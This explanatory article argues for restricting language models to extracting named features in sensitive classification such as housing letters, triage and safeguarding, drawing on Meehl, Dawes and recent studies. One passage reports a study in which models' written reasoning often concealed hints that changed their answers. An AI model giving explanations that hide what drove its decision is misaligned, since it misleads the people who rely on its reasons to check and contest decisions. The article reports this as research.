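# Using language models to extract features, not to make the final decision, in sensitive classification

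## What does it mean to use a language model as a feature extractor?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can then answer questions about almost any document. Hospitals, banks and public offices have to sort many documents about people, such as clinical notes, loan applications and letters asking for help. A language model can read a letter and choose its category. It can also be used as a feature extractor, which means that it reports a few features of the letter and a scorecard, a statistical model or a member of staff chooses the category. A feature is a named, recorded property of a case, such as "the letter mentions an eviction notice". The component whose output settles the category is the final judge.

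Whether a language model extracts features or makes the final decision matters most in sensitive classification, which means sorting people or their cases into categories where an error can seriously harm someone.

### Three sensitive tasks

In an emergency department, a nurse writes a few lines about each arriving patient and the department decides who can wait. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, gives "very critical situations for the life and health of persons" as the reason for treating triage software strictly. In consumer credit, a lender turns income and payment history into a score, and a wrong score can lead the lender to refuse someone a mortgage. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of worked examples for the Act, classifies both tasks as high-risk, along with software that ranks social housing applications by urgency.

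In the third case, safeguarding, a teacher or doctor in England who worries about a child sends a referral to the local children's social care service. Staff there check the information against local threshold criteria and choose one of several pathways within 24 hours, according to the CSA Centre's *What happens when a referral is received*. A social worker has one working day to decide on the type of response, according to *Local referral process*, from the government's Enough campaign. Some referrals end with no further action, some end with an assessment that the child is not in need, and the rest open an "episode of need", the term used in *Children in need*, from Explore education statistics. Roughly 400,000 children are in need, according to the same statistics.

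In all three tasks, much of the evidence can arrive as free text. The two possible mistakes, such as overlooking a child in danger and investigating a family without cause, also do different kinds of harm.

### Direct prediction and extract-then-predict

Write x for the text and y for the category or risk. In direct prediction, a language model M goes from one to the other in a single step:

y = M(x)

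In extract-then-predict, the work has two stages:

y = g(f(x))

Here f is the language model, which only fills in the feature values. The combining rule g is a fixed formula, a scorecard or a trained statistical model that turns those values into a score or category. Because g never receives the letter, two letters with the same feature values get the same score, however differently they are worded.

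The schema is the fixed list of features and the values each may take. An entry can be very short. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had a model grade the methodological rigor of scientific abstracts. Their prompt defines rigor and tells the model to answer only low, medium or high, without explanation. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) write each entry as a name, a closed set of values and a description of what each value means. Their feature for the depth of a book review has four levels, and the top one requires several paragraphs with specific examples. Grading rigor takes more judgment than spotting an eviction notice, but both count as features here.

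The same language model can serve as M or as f. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, in both roles on the same cases. For direct prediction, they asked it for the class in one prompt. For feature extraction, they had it answer ten yes/no questions about each case and trained a simple statistical model on the answers.

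*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes decision models, which choose an option, from extraction models, which return a value. A decision model's confidence is the chance that it picked the right option, while an extraction model's confidence is the chance that the extracted value matches the truth. A system can therefore be 99% confident that a letter mentions an eviction notice without assessing whether the case is urgent. The guide's distinction is slightly different, though, because it counts every yes/no answer as a decision. For sensitive classification, it seems more useful to distinguish answers about what the text contains from answers about what should happen to the person.

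### A worked example: the housing letter

Suppose a housing office receives more letters than its staff can read in a day and wants to rank them by urgency. The example is invented, and so are its numbers. The schema has three yes/no features: the letter mentions an eviction notice (E), a child lives in the home (C), and the dwelling is unsafe (U). Each takes the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The combining rule is:

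log-odds = −2.0 + 1.5·E + 1.0·C + 1.2·U

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To get back to a probability, the office applies the logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Logistic regression is a statistical method that estimates weights like these from past cases with known outcomes. Under this rule, an eviction notice adds 1.5 to the log-odds of urgency, which multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, whatever else the letter contains.

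A parent with an eviction notice and a four-year-old sends a letter that reports nothing wrong with the flat. The log-odds are −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.607 = 0.62.

Three yes/no features allow only eight kinds of letter, so the office can write out everything its combining rule will ever do:

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability of urgency |
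|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Child | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Unsafe dwelling | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Eviction notice | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Child, unsafe dwelling | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Eviction notice, child | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Eviction notice, unsafe dwelling | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| All three | 1.7 | 0.85 |

Staff or a tenants' group can object to a line of this table before it is applied to anyone's letter. Direct prediction has no comparable table to review, because the table would need a line for every letter anyone might write.

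The table does not protect against a reading error. Suppose the parent wrote "we have to be out by the 30th" and the model recorded no eviction notice. The log-odds fall to −2.0 + 1.0 = −1.0, and the probability to 1 / (1 + e^1.0) = 1 / 3.718 = 0.27. The letter now ranks below one from a tenant who has an eviction notice and no children. The combining rule worked as the office designed it, but one of its inputs was false. The record contains the line "eviction notice: no", so someone can find the mistake, but only by comparing the record with the letter.

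### Other roles a model can have

Classification systems can also use language models in three other ways. A model can convert the text into an embedding, a long vector of numbers that a separate statistical model takes as input. It can propose features or rules while people are designing the system. Or it can summarize the case for a person who then decides.

A language model's role counts as restricted here if something else decides the category and everything the model passes on about a case is a named value that a person can check against the text.

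| Role | What the model passes on | What settles the category | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | A category or risk | The model | No |
| Feature extraction | Values from a schema | A combining rule or a person | Yes |
| Embeddings | Hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers | A trained statistical model | No, fails the second condition |
| Proposing features or rules | Definitions, before any live case | Whatever system people then build | Yes, for individual cases |
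| Summary for a person | Free text | A person | No, fails the second condition |

Proposing features is the least obvious of these roles. Barlier and Skrlj have a large model, GPT-5.4, propose about 90 feature definitions at a time, and a much cheaper one, GPT-4.1-nano, apply each definition to each text. The large model has real influence over which facts count, but it doesn't judge any particular applicant, and people can read its list before they adopt it. (The part on building the pipeline covers how designers choose among the proposals.) If the resulting system then uses a language model to decide each case, that model is in the direct-prediction role, and the system no longer limits language models to feature extraction.

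No schema limits what a language model puts in a summary, even though summarizing seems like a modest use of the model and leaves a person in charge. The summary can leave out an eviction notice or describe the writer as "demanding", though nobody specified in advance that it should do either.

### Embeddings: features without names

The embedding design closely resembles extract-then-predict. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model, a sentence and a question about its category. They ignored the answer and trained a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers in the model's final internal layer, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The formula is the same as in the housing office example, but with 4,096 inputs instead of three.

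Across 17 tasks, including spam, clickbait and the tone of financial news, the regression reached a mean accuracy of 0.80 after training on 100 labelled examples. The small model's own answers scored 0.62, and GPT-4's scored 0.77. GPT-4 was a leading model when the tests were run in late 2023, so that comparison is now old. The gap between 0.80 and 0.62 is more interesting because both figures come from the same small model processing the same sentences.

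The algebra in the paper explains how this can happen. To answer "Yes" or "No", the model computes a score for each word as a weighted sum of those same 4,096 numbers, and the difference between the two scores is its log-odds for "Yes". *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly explains to newcomers that a language model is like a very large logistic regression whose predictors are thousands of latent features that it computes itself. Direct prediction therefore also combines features with weights. Buckmann and Hill kept the features and learned new weights from labelled examples. They later found the same pattern in economic data with Quynh Anh Nguyen. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear regression on models' internal numbers estimated figures such as county unemployment better than the models' written answers did.

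The numbers in an embedding have no names. Nobody can say what the 2,000th number stands for, so nobody can check it against the letter or object to its weight. This is a practical problem when examples are few. Buckmann and Hill calculate that with seven or fewer examples per class, at least one of the 4,096 numbers should separate the classes perfectly by chance. A housing officer would notice if a rule gave weight to "the letter mentions a Tuesday", but cannot notice the equivalent in an embedding. The method still gives good results on small samples, which Buckmann and Hill credit to the strong correlation among the numbers.

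Explanations have to come from experiments on the finished system. In an earlier version of the paper, *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), the two economists deleted one word at a time from a sentence and measured how far the embedding moved relative to the boundary between the classes. They then compared the results with the words they had marked as important in 30 financial phrases. The rank correlation with the first annotator was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical units. This is useful evidence about which words move the score, but it does not give a caseworker a list of facts to confirm or correct.

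A classifier can use named features without losing much accuracy. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports a test in which a logistic regression predicted which of two replies had persuaded the author of an online post. It was right 62.1% of the time with 16 named features and 61.6% of the time with an embedding of 3,072 numbers. Each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the two methods are effectively tied, and neither did very well.

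### How to measure a classifier

An office needs to know how often the result is wrong and in which direction, whichever design it picks. For example, it might have scores for six letters whose true urgency later became clear. The three urgent letters scored 0.85, 0.62 and 0.27, the last one too low because the model missed an eviction notice. The three non-urgent letters scored 0.38, 0.12 and 0.12.

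To act on the scores, the office needs a decision threshold, and it treats any letter that scores at or above that threshold as urgent. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three urgent letters and clears all three of the others. Sensitivity is the share of true cases caught, here 2/3, and specificity is the share of non-cases cleared, here 3/3. If the office lowers the threshold to 0.25, it catches every urgent letter but also flags the non-urgent letter that scored 0.38, so sensitivity rises to 3/3 and specificity falls to 2/3.

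AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the cases, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six letters form nine pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent letter. The urgent letter scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the model had read the third letter correctly, the AUROC would be 1.

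Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. Of a hundred letters that score 0.62, about 62 should turn out to be urgent. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the letters. If the office divided every score by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be far too low.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of them and missed 20, a sensitivity of 95%. Of the 460 women with benign tumours, it cleared 296 and wrongly flagged 164, a specificity of 64%. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but understated their risk, since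 there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold must be based on the harms of each kind of error, and they report that clinicians in different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. The same reasoning applies to a housing office or a safeguarding team, where the threshold is a judgment about people that no language model or regression can supply from the data alone.

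Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, can hide poor performance on one class. If 5 letters in 100 are urgent, a system that calls every letter non-urgent is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. In the credit-risk test by Butler and colleagues, direct prediction was right 50.7% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. But the model labelled most borrowers a risk, so it caught 80–84% of the risky ones and cleared only 14–26% of the safe ones.

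Extract-then-predict lets the office take these measurements for each feature separately, as well as for the final ranking, which can be measured with any classifier. If staff collect 100 letters that mention an eviction notice and the model finds the notice in 90, its sensitivity for that feature is 0.90. The office can learn this before it chooses any weights.

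## Why separate reading the text from making the decision?

The argument for limiting a language model to feature extraction assumes that reading a case and weighing its facts are separate tasks, and that someone good at the first may be poor at the second. Psychologists found this pattern in human experts decades before language models existed. The argument also assumes that language models have a similar weakness, and that an institution can check and answer for a formula in ways it cannot for a model's verdict. The evidence for these last two assumptions is uneven, and each faces a serious objection.

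### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared experts with formulas. In clinical prediction, an expert forms an overall judgment from the information about a person, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines that information. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and the formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) judged that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

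The oldest of these comparisons dates from 1928. For each of 3,000 parole cases from Illinois prisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Predictions that a prisoner would succeed on parole were right 76% of the time when based on this count, and 85% and 80% of the time when made by two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right 69% of the time using the count, and 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful, while the count covered every case.

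Grove and Meehl report a much larger review of 136 studies of medical, psychological and other predictions about people. They counted a difference as real only if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions being right. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two tied in 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, which gave them an advantage. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a type of case in which experts do better, but the eight studies in which they did had nothing obvious in common.

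### Good readers, poor weighers

These contests can mix up how data are collected with how they are combined, since a formula can include an interviewer's impression and an expert's overall judgment can draw on a test score. The psychologist Jack Sawyer therefore separated the two steps in a 1966 review. For language models, this distinction matters more than the overall tally, because extract-then-predict still relies on a fallible model to read the text and replaces only the combining step.

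In one early study with this structure, the researcher Wittman tried to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Raters scored 30 items from each patient's social history and psychiatric examination, ranging from plain facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive judgments about character. Wittman also used judgment to weight the items, guided by earlier studies. Grove and Meehl give the results for five groups of patients, from full remission to no improvement. Averaged over all 343 patients, the scale was right for about 81% and the psychiatric staff for about 45%, so interpretive judgments were evidently good enough as inputs.

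Meehl's book describes an even closer parallel, in which skilled readers used a client's first interview to predict how much the client would progress. The readers rated several specific factors, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with progress in a fresh sample of 47 clients. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The same readers' overall yes-or-no predictions from the same interviews did not predict progress, and the readers did not agree with one another.

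The best-known example is Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The correlations between these severity ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, and some were in the wrong direction. But a regression that combined the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival time. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), concluded that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it".

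### Why adding up a few facts works

Dawes went further and argued that the formula does not need good weights. He called a linear model "improper" if its weights are all equal, chosen by intuition, or derived by imitating an expert. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for four of the tasks he discusses. For the last column, researchers estimated the weights by regression on some cases and tested them on others.

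| Task | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

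The formulas in the second column capture only the judges' own habits. A researcher fits a regression to a judge's past predictions and then uses the regression instead of the judge. The regression predicts better than the judge. The traditional explanation is that it applies the judge's policy the same way every time, while context and irrelevant details sway the judge. But formulas with equal weights predict better still, so the judges' policies were not especially good either.

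A little algebra shows why a simple sum can be so effective. Take M features on a common scale, where feature i has correlation rᵢ with the outcome and the features have an average correlation r̄ with one another. The correlation between their equally weighted sum and the outcome is:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)·r̄)

Several weak features can predict an outcome better together than any one of them alone, because their errors partly cancel. If four standardized features each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates 1.2 / √6.4 = 0.47 with the outcome. Changing the weights often makes little difference, provided that their signs are right. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80.

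Equal weights suit an office with few past cases. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to beat equal ones, which would be 45 to 60 letters for the three-feature housing rule. Each feature does have to point in a consistent direction, so that an eviction notice makes a letter more urgent whatever else is in it. Formulas can also include interactions, such as treating a child in an unsafe flat as worse than the two facts added together. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with interactions did only about two percentage points better against experts than formulas without them, after setting aside one very large study.

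The bank loan officers Dawes discusses are a partial exception. Forty-three of them predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right about 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the formulas that imitated them. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

People who work with formulas often object that a formula makes obvious mistakes. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula for this reason, though nobody had found a judge who outperformed it. The objection has some force for text, since a letter can contain something alarming that no schema covers. Dawes answers that exceptions have hidden victims. If a university admits a student with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked into. Similarly, when staff move one letter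 up a housing queue, they push another down.

### Do findings about people apply to language models?

We shouldn't assume that findings about human judges apply to language models. Human judges get distracted, and many know little about how test scores are distributed or how well they predict anything. Language models have different limitations. Buckmann and Hill show algebraically that a language model also combines features with weights internally, so it does have a formula, but unless someone trains the model further, that formula isn't fitted to this outcome among these people.

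That could be a large handicap or a small one. The equal-weight formulas in Dawes's table were not fitted to outcomes either, and they still beat the judges. If a language model applied sensible weights consistently, it might do about as well as those formulas without any local data. Only testing the model can show whether it is consistent.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran such a test on intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. Their data covered 1,451 adults from three hospitals, with 18 recorded values for each, including pupil reactions, consciousness scores, and whether the patient needed drugs to support blood pressure. A boosted-tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, was trained on 1,016 of these patients, chosen at random. The team then used the other 435 patients, of whom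 86 died in hospital, to compare this model with GPT-5.3 Instant, a general-purpose model accessed through the ChatGPT website in March 2026.

The language model received the same 18 values and had to estimate each patient's probability of death. It did not have to read clinical notes, so the study isolates the step of combining the values, much as Meehl's comparisons did, and does not measure how well the model extracts facts from text.

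Kuo and colleagues tried four prompts. The plain prompt contained no examples, and another included examples of past patients. The other two, one with examples and one without, asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows the results if a hospital classifies every patient with a probability of death of at least 0.5 as likely to die. The counts were calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities, so some may be off by one.

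| Method | Deaths caught (of 86) | Survivors wrongly flagged (of 349) | Share of flagged patients who died | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 83 | 154 | 35% | 0.874 |
| Examples | 85 | 216 | 28% | 0.861 |
| Examples and step-by-step reasoning | 77 | 115 | 40% | 0.864 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77 | 123 | 39% | 0.868 |
| Trained boosted-tree model | 50 | 17 | 75% | 0.913 |

The first four rows cover the same patients and the same language model. Depending on the prompt, the model wrongly flagged between 115 and 216 survivors and missed between one and nine deaths.

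Part of this comes from using only example patients who had died, which may have pushed the model towards predicting death. When neither prompt included examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning still cut false alarms from 154 to 123 and raised missed deaths from three to nine. The team ran each prompt once over the whole group, so some of the difference may be variation between runs.

The AUROC hardly changed from prompt to prompt, which means the model ranked the patients about equally well each time, but the scale of its probabilities changed. Kuo and colleagues also picked a separate threshold for each method using the Youden index, which is highest where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. These thresholds were between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language model and 0.16 for the trained model. With them, the four prompts performed almost identically, with sensitivities of 74–76%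 and specificities of 75–76%. The trained model reached 83% on both.

This weakens the argument from prompt sensitivity quite a lot. A hospital that fixes its prompt and tunes the threshold on past patients can remove much of the instability, as long as the prompt and the model stay the same. It would still be left with a less accurate ranking, at least in this study. The trained model also had a head start, because it had learned from 1,016 patients at the same three hospitals and the language model had not. GPT-5.3 Instant is a fast chat model from early 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. It would be unwise to treat a gap of 0.04 in AUROC as permanent. (The part on whether restriction costs accuracy compares the two designs on text.)

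### Probabilities that nobody fitted to outcomes

A logistic regression calculates a patient's 30% risk of death from how often similar patients died, whereas a language model generates "0.30" the same way it generates its other words. The language model's number may reflect a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody has adjusted it to match the death rate in a particular hospital.

Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration, and they warn against treating the different thresholds as direct evidence of miscalibration, but their results allow a rough check. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, at least half of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.5 or more should die. Under the language model's four prompts, only 28–40% did. Each group had roughly 190 to 300 patients, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Under every prompt, the language model overstated the risk for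 the patients it flagged. For the trained model, 75% of such patients died, which is consistent with calibration but does not prove it.

A hospital could use its own records to correct the model's numbers. If patients who receive "0.80" die 35% of the time, a conversion table can replace 0.80 with 0.35. This is a sensible fix and takes far less work than a schema, but it requires past cases with known outcomes, and the table becomes unreliable if the prompt or the model changes. The table also cannot improve how the model ranks patients by risk.

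Valdes Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that commercial language model services often return only a category, or a measure of likelihood that differs between providers and versions. A smaller classifier that an institution trains and runs itself gives a score for every category, and staff can calibrate those scores.

### Explanations that may not match the cause

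A language model can also generate an explanation of its verdict, often in clear and sensible prose. If the explanation reliably described what led to the verdict, a caseworker could read the reasons and object to the bad ones, and there would be much less need for a separate combining rule.

A model's explanation of its answer is more text from the same model, and it does not have to match the computation that produced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether the two match by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and exam questions are not decisions about people. Still, the experiment shows that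 a fluent explanation can leave out something that changed the answer. If a model were judging a tenant's letter, that could be the writer's spelling or surname.

The intensive-care study offers weaker evidence on the same point. Kuo and colleagues asked the language model to rank the 18 values by importance, and compared its rankings with a standard measure of how much each value contributed to the trained model's predictions. The rank correlations were between 0.32 and 0.47. The language model put the patient's motor score near the top, while the trained model made little use of it. This shows that a ranking that looks medically reasonable can be a poor guide to which recorded values predicted death in these hospitals. The language model may still be right that the motor score matters medically, because other values may carry the same information. The comparison also did not examine what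 drove the language model's own predictions.

In the housing rule, the listed weights alone produce the score, so the calculation is also the explanation. Only simple rules have this advantage. A boosted-tree model needs a separate method to estimate what each value contributed, and few caseworkers could follow its trees. Dawes's results suggest that using a short formula instead often loses little accuracy.

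### What an institution can do with a fixed rule

Another argument concerns who is responsible for the model's verdicts, rather than whether they are good. Dawes's article contains a clear example of this argument from long before language models.

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they believed would stop an armed attacker more effectively. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side argued for a bullet and found ballistics experts to support it. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman split the question in two. First, they asked the policymakers what mattered, and the policymakers named three things: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Then they asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those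 three points, without recommending a bullet.

The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The formula picked a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes admits that the problem was easier than it looked. For all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was both more effective and less harmful, so any set of weights would have chosen one of those eight. The experts described the bullets, and people who answered to the public decided how much each property should count. The same division of labour applies to other public decisions, though most have no solution this good.

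In extract-then-predict, the language model is like a ballistics expert in a trial, supplying findings but not deciding the case. The housing office decides that an eviction notice counts for 1.5 and an unsafe dwelling for 1.2, and it can publish, defend and change those numbers. It can also choose the threshold based on the harm each kind of error would do. Years later, an auditor can put the recorded features back into the formula and get the same score.

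The weights often come from a regression on past cases, so the office doesn't fully choose them. But it does choose which outcome to predict and which features may count, and it sees the weights before adopting them. If the regression gives a negative weight to having a child in the home, perhaps because past staff neglected families, someone can notice and reject that weight.

Stability over time is a more practical benefit. Valdes Gonzalez notes that an institution that stores its own classifier can record its version, reproduce old predictions, and go back to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. With a hosted language model, the provider can change the model without the customer doing anything. This argument is based on how such services work, since the paper's experiments used film reviews and news topics, not sensitive cases. Kuo and colleagues had this problem with the ChatGPT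 website, which did not show exactly which version of the model had answered, so nobody can repeat their test under identical conditions.

An institution can avoid most of the problems caused by vendor updates by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, which makes direct prediction reproducible as well. Vendor updates are therefore as much a reason to self-host as to restrict hosted models.

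### The model still does the reading

The most obvious objection to this design is that a language model also performs the extraction. If the model's verdicts change with the wording of a prompt, the features it extracts may change too. A fixed rule for combining those features does little to make decisions consistent if the features themselves vary.

Suppose that after a vendor's update, the model starts recording an eviction notice even when a landlord has only threatened eviction. The office estimated the feature's weight of 1.5 when the feature meant a formal notice. A letter with a threat and nothing else now scores 0.38 instead of 0.12, even though the formula hasn't changed.

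The best reason to separate the two steps is that people can check a reading more easily than they can often check a verdict. Two members of staff can settle whether a letter mentions an eviction notice by looking at it. Whether the case is urgent may become clear only months later, and sometimes never does, because the office's own response changes what happens next. If the office keeps 200 letters for which staff have confirmed every feature, it can run an updated model on them the same afternoon. If only the eviction field has changed, staff can tighten its definition. If the model predicted urgency directly, the same test would show that some scores had gone up, but not which fact the model was treating differently.

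Checking is quicker still if the model has to point to the passage behind each value. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, makes this a separate requirement for banking documents. A reviewer should be able to find and confirm the source of each substantive claim, and a claim without a traceable source fails even if it is true. Ahuja, who works in investment banking, sums up the approach as "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human". Ahuja uses "predict" loosely, since most of the tasks involve extracting or comparing facts.

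Ahuja's results are also weak evidence that extraction depends less on the choice of model. On a scale from 0 to 5, an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, trailed leading models of May 2026 by more than two points at finding precedents and at writing company profiles, but by 0.84 on the simplest extraction task. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only five tasks and other language models did the scoring.

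The combining rule also limits how much one misreading can change the score. A missed eviction notice can still push a letter below the threshold, but the office can calculate the largest possible effect from the weights in advance. When the model gives the verdict directly, the effect of one misunderstood sentence has no comparable limit. The rule protects less well if a prompt change causes errors in several fields at once, because those errors add up.

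This works best for plain facts. Some features, such as whether a letter is "threatening" or a parent is "cooperative", are themselves judgments. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, draws on measurement theory to explain that a score is valid only if it can be interpreted in terms of a clearly defined concept, and that agreement with reference labels is only part of showing this. It cites research on posts from marginalized communities in which annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who did not. Two members of staff might likewise read the same letter and never agree on whether it is "threatening".

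Their guidelines also include the question of whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. Writing a schema forces designers to consider that question for each feature, while they can skip it when they prompt the model only for a verdict. But if the schema is full of loaded terms, the model still makes much of the decision, and the reply to the objection fails.

### Which reasons would survive a better model?

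The claim that language models weigh facts poorly is the one most likely to become outdated. It depends on comparisons like the intensive-care study, and a stronger model, or one trained on local outcomes, could close the gap. Sensitivity to prompts could also disappear. If a future model made the same decisions under all four of Kuo and colleagues' prompts, and its probabilities were well calibrated, little would remain of the argument from stability or calibration. Meehl's findings are about people, so they could not be used to defend that argument.

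Better models may well produce more accurate explanations of their decisions, but a caseworker cannot tell from one convincing explanation whether it is accurate. Researchers would have to show that a model's explanations are accurate with experiments like the one with the hints, and repeat them for each new model.

Who sets the trade-offs is a separate question from how accurate the model is. With a model that makes the decision directly, an office can still describe its priorities in the prompt and set a threshold on the model's score to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each urgent case it catches. But it cannot fix how much an eviction notice should count relative to an unsafe dwelling and then verify that every letter was treated the same way. If tenants and staff disagree about that weighting, a more accurate model does not settle the disagreement, because it only better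 predicts whichever outcome somebody chose.

The ability to contest a decision also remains valuable however good the model becomes. Suppose the parent from the housing example learns that the office recorded no eviction notice. The parent can send a copy, and staff can say in advance that the probability will rise from 0.27 to 0.62. With direct prediction the office could run the model again on the corrected letter, but neither the parent nor the staff would know beforehand whether the notice mattered. (Whether the law entitles people to such reasons is a separate matter, which the part on legal duties covers.)

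These lasting reasons are about authority and fair procedure, so they can conflict with accuracy. If direct prediction caught many more children in danger than any published rule could, a safeguarding team would struggle to defend the rule on the ground that parents can challenge it.

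## How is such a pipeline built, and who chooses the features?

An extract-then-predict system is mostly ordinary software built around a call to a language model. Its builders must still decide which features to record and which outcome to predict. Both choices are hard, and researchers have tested how well language models can help with each.

*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study, gives an unusually detailed plan for the extraction half of the pipeline. It will test whether facts from patients' records help software find prostate cancer on MRI scans. Many of those facts, such as smoking and family history, appear only in letters and reports, so a language model will extract them for about 5,200 patients. The study has no results yet, and a neural network that also processes the scans will make the final prediction, but a housing office could copy the extraction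 steps almost unchanged.

### Writing the schema and the prompt

Each entry in the schema needs a name, permitted values and an instruction for awkward cases. Huang and colleagues allow true, false or null for diabetes, where null means the text does not mention it. The model may answer "false" only if a letter explicitly states that the patient does not have diabetes, and it may not infer diabetes from the drugs a patient takes. Relatives by marriage do not count towards a family history of cancer.

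The housing office defines "eviction notice" as a formal notice that the tenant has received, so its instruction excludes a landlord's threats. To find out whether a child lives in the home, the office has the model extract the age of the youngest person there, then uses code to determine whether that age is a child's.

The prompt contains the schema, the letter and a few fixed rules. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, the model returns one value for each field and quotes the exact words that support it. If it can't quote anything, it must return null. The team will adjust the prompt using data from 50 patients and then freeze it.

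An office can request the fields one at a time or all at once. Balek and colleagues extracted 62 features from each of 5,000 scientific abstracts, using a separate prompt for each feature, for a total of 310,000 prompts. Butler and colleagues had their model answer ten questions about a case in a single call. Separate prompts prevent one answer from influencing the next, but the model has to process the same text again for each one.

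Suppose the parent from the housing example wrote: "The landlord served notice last week and we have to be out by the 30th. It's just me and my son, who is 4. I've rung every agency in town." The filled-in schema might look like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Model's value | Supporting quotation | Found in the letter? | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction notice | Yes, no, unknown | Yes | "The landlord served notice last week" | Yes | Yes |
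| Age of youngest person | Number with unit, unknown | 4 years | "my son, who is 4" | Yes | 4 years |
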